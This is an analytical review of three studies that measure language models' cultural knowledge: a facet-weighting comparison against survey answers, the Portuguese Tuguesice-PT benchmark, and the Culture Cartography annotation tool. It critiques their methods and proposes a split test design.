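cosine similarity = Σⱼ *vⱼv̂ⱼ* / (√Σⱼ *vⱼ*² × √Σⱼ *v̂ⱼ*²)

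The researchers also used Pearson correlation, which applies the same formula after subtracting each set's average, and the mean of the squared differences.

GPT-4o matched people's answers best in France, Italy and Mexico, and Gemini did best in the other six countries. Claude scored lowest in every country. For GPT-4o and Claude, but not for Gemini, the match was worse in countries culturally more distant from the United States. All three models' answers were spread fairly evenly over the facets, whereas people's answers concentrated on a few.

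Van Liemt and colleagues also calculated each model's error, *v̂ⱼ* − *vⱼ*, for each country and facet. Any two models' errors had a correlation of about 0.97. The researchers conclude that the models share a bias towards an outsider's or tourist's view, which comes from their training data, and that switching to another model would hardly help.

### Problems with the comparison

The paper presents its baseline as "bottom-up", but the respondents influenced only the weights. The facets came from Dev and colleagues' framework, and Davani and Dev worked on both papers. History is a topic in that framework but not one of the 11 facets, so the answer "Berlin Wall" counted as architecture.

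The labelling also removed much of what people wrote. The printed instructions limit the model to one category per answer, and the percentages fit this exactly. Brazil's, for example, correspond to 464 labels for 464 respondents. The paper's examples, however, show answers with up to four labels. One French respondent mentioned bread and wine, berets, and a grumbling way of talking. The examples label this answer as cuisine, fashion and communication, but only one of those labels can have counted towards the percentages.

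Religion shows how much the weights depend on labelling. Rituals received only 3.4% of the labels on average, although religion or tradition was the most popular choice in the survey's closed question. This is partly because temples were labelled as architecture, including a Hindu temple in Ayodhya and a Japanese answer of "shrines and temples". That facet also includes natural places, such as Vesuvius. The question probably raised its share further by listing "artifacts" first among the things to mention. Its 45% weight is therefore poor evidence that people care more about buildings than about religion or food.

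The researchers checked 258 labelled answers and found that 97% of the labels were correct. This check could detect wrong labels but not missing ones.

The models' answers went through a different procedure, in which the labelling model could record every facet in an answer. These answers were often several paragraphs long, while some people wrote a single word, such as "accents". Even if every answer mentioned architecture, it could reach 45% of a model's mentions only if the other ten facets each appeared in about 12% of answers on average. A general description of a country is rarely so narrow, so a large mismatch was likely whatever the models knew.

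This also makes the correlation of 0.97 much less striking. Each model's error on a facet is its emphasis minus the same human weight, so a facet with a very high human weight produces a large negative error for all three models. The human weights have a standard deviation of about 12.6 percentage points. If each model's emphasis varied around an even spread with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of the other models, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.975. The models may well share a bias, but this correlation cannot show it. Comparing the models' emphasis without subtracting the human weights would be a better test.

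The link with distance from the United States has a similar weakness. A description that gave every facet equal space, which takes no knowledge of any country, would have a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the French answers, 0.63 with the German, 0.54 with the Indian and 0.50 with the Japanese. It scores worse for India and Japan because more people there gave answers that counted as architecture. This may not be the whole explanation, since Gemini showed no such trend.

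People and models also answered different questions. People said what mattered most in their own culture, while models responded to general requests for information, sometimes from someone planning a visit. Van Liemt and colleagues defend the difference by arguing that their prompts resemble real use. But an Indian who names a temple as most important might still expect a description of India to mention food. Researchers could check this by asking people to describe their country to a stranger, then labelling both sets of answers the same way.

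### A Portuguese test without a definition of culture

The Portuguese guidelines in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) let the people who write the questions choose the elements. Branco and colleagues object to using one set of categories, such as history, food and holidays, for many cultures, because this imposes an outsider's view on all of them. Their guidelines therefore do not define culture or list topics.

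The guidelines also require each question to have one short, factual answer that is at least three years old and that anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal would know. The answer should differ from the one that people in other Portuguese-speaking countries would give. Writers should avoid stereotypes and slang, and ideally choose questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong.

A question must also avoid proper names and not name the country, as if one Portuguese person were talking to another. "What is the capital of stone soup?" is acceptable (the answer is Almeirim, a town known for the dish), but a question about "the Venice of Portugal" is not.

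Nine students aged 19 to 25 wrote questions under these rules, and a separate team checked them. The resulting test, Tuguesice-PT, has 327 questions. For comparison, the researchers translated and adapted 232 questions from BLEnD, an international test about everyday life. They ran both tests twice, once with the question alone and once with an added instruction to assume a Portuguese context. Gervásio is a version of Meta's Llama with further training on Portuguese text.

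| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, Portugal named | BLEnD, question alone | BLEnD, Portugal named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |

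(Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026), in *CLARIN-PT-LDB*, a public ranking of models for Portuguese, give the larger Gervásio 30.76% on the question alone. No whole number of correct answers out of 327 produces that figure, so it is probably a misprint for 39.76%.)

Naming Portugal in the instruction more than doubled Gemini's score on Tuguesice-PT. Gemini could evidently produce many answers that it did not give when the prompt didn't state the country. The instruction made little difference on BLEnD, whose questions usually name the country already.

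Branco and colleagues conclude that their guidelines better distinguish models specialised in a culture from other models. Without an instruction naming Portugal, the larger Gervásio leads the larger Llama by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT and by less than 2 on BLEnD. But with that instruction, neither Gervásio model beats the Llama of the same size on Tuguesice-PT. The extra training seems to have made the larger Gervásio more likely to answer questions as if they were about Portugal, without clearly adding to its knowledge of the country.

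It is debatable whether a model should assume that a question in Portuguese is about Portugal. The question's spelling and vocabulary can point to Portugal, but Brazil has about twenty times as many people, and a short question may contain no clues. Dev and colleagues argue that a model without clues should acknowledge the ambiguity. On Tuguesice-PT, a model that asked which country the user meant would get no credit.

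The published examples are also more conventional than the paper's title suggests. They include the first king, the year of the republican revolution and the northernmost city. Anyone with a map can name the northernmost city, so that question fails one of the conditions for a cultural question given earlier. The examples are conventional largely because of the rules, since facts that everybody knows and that have one short answer are likely to be school facts. Requiring answers that everybody knows also excludes customs known mainly in the Azores or among Portuguese Roma. Leaving culture undefined gave the students some freedom, but the requirements for an answer still determined much of what they could ask.

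### Letting people correct a model's questions

*Culture Cartography* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2025) divides the choice of elements between local people and a language model. It introduces a tool that starts from a topic, such as gifts, drawn from the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of features found in all human societies. The model proposes up to five questions on the topic and up to five answers to each. It then estimates the probability that each answer is correct, and the tool highlights answers with a probability of 40% or less.

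The local person can edit, delete or replace anything, and the model uses the changes to generate its next questions. In one example, the model generates a question about Christmas gifts in Indonesia, and a Muslim woman from Java changes the topic to gifts at Eid al-Fitr in Javanese culture. One answer is *salam tempel*, small sums in new banknotes that older relatives give to children.

The researchers recruited 19 Indonesians and 9 Nigerians through Upwork, a website for freelance work. These people wrote about 1,100 answers with the tool, and about 2,000 to fixed questions that they could not change. Seven models then had to list up to 100 answers to each question. The score is the share of people's answers that a model also found:

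recall = people's answers that appear in the model's list / all of people's answers

| Model | Indonesia, fixed questions | Indonesia, edited freely | Nigeria, fixed questions | Nigeria, edited freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 85% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 66% | 83% | 70% |

The models missed more when people could change the questions. For example, DeepSeek R1 did not mention *baseprah*, a meal in Borneo at which people of different social ranks eat together. Web search did not help GPT-4o, whose recall fell to 62% for Indonesia and 55% for Nigeria, although only the Nigerian drop was statistically significant.

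Ziems and colleagues take this as evidence that the method finds knowledge that is important to local people and missing from models. The claim that models lack this knowledge is well supported, though the fixed questions dealt only with norms of behaviour, so part of the gap could come from the difference in topics. Its importance to local people is less certain, because nobody asked other Indonesians or Nigerians whether these elements mattered to them. Participants also received a bonus for larger edits, which rewarded changing a question even when it was already good.

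The Indonesians came from 13 ethnic and language groups, so many groups had only one or two representatives. All participants needed internet access and enough English to use Upwork. The local choices in this study therefore came from a few people with unusual skills.

### Local choice and comparability

Shared categories are useful because they allow some comparison between countries. If every country has 50 questions about food, a low score for Nigeria and a high score for France at least concern the same broad subject. If Nigerians instead choose community meals and the Portuguese choose kings, the two scores measure knowledge of almost unrelated subjects. Researchers can still use each country's questions to rank models on that country, because every model answers the same ones.

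A test could keep the same categories for every country but weight them by how important local people consider each one. Dev and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment because cultures differ in how much they value each part of life. Such weights can change the ranking of models and make totals from different countries hard to compare. If a model scored 90% on food and 60% on customs for both France and India, and those were the only two categories, the weights from *Cultural Authenticity* would give it a total of 78% for France and 62% for India.

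Importance is also hard to measure reliably. In the same survey, religion looks central or marginal depending on whether people choose from a list or a model labels their answers. A test maker who wants weights that reflect local importance should ask local people to rate the test's own categories, for instance by dividing 100 points among them. Respondents should come from different regions, age groups and religions.

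Even an accurate average can disadvantage minorities. Fewer than 2% of Indonesians are Hindu, so if questions were weighted by population, Balinese Hindu festivals would barely affect the total score. Dev and colleagues warn that testing only dominant norms could reinforce an oppressive status quo, because people within a community also dispute and change those norms. Including a minimum number of questions for each large minority, and scoring them separately, would keep these festivals visible in the results.

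A reasonable compromise is to divide the test in two. One half would use the same categories and equal weights in every country, and only this half would be used to compare countries. For the other half, local people would write questions about whatever they consider important, without a list of topics, and a different group of local people would rate how much each question matters.

The second half would also test the categories themselves. Once the questions were written, two annotators could try to sort them into the twelve categories. If a third of the questions that local people rated highly fit no category, the list would be missing much of what those people value, and researchers could use the leftover questions to identify categories to add.
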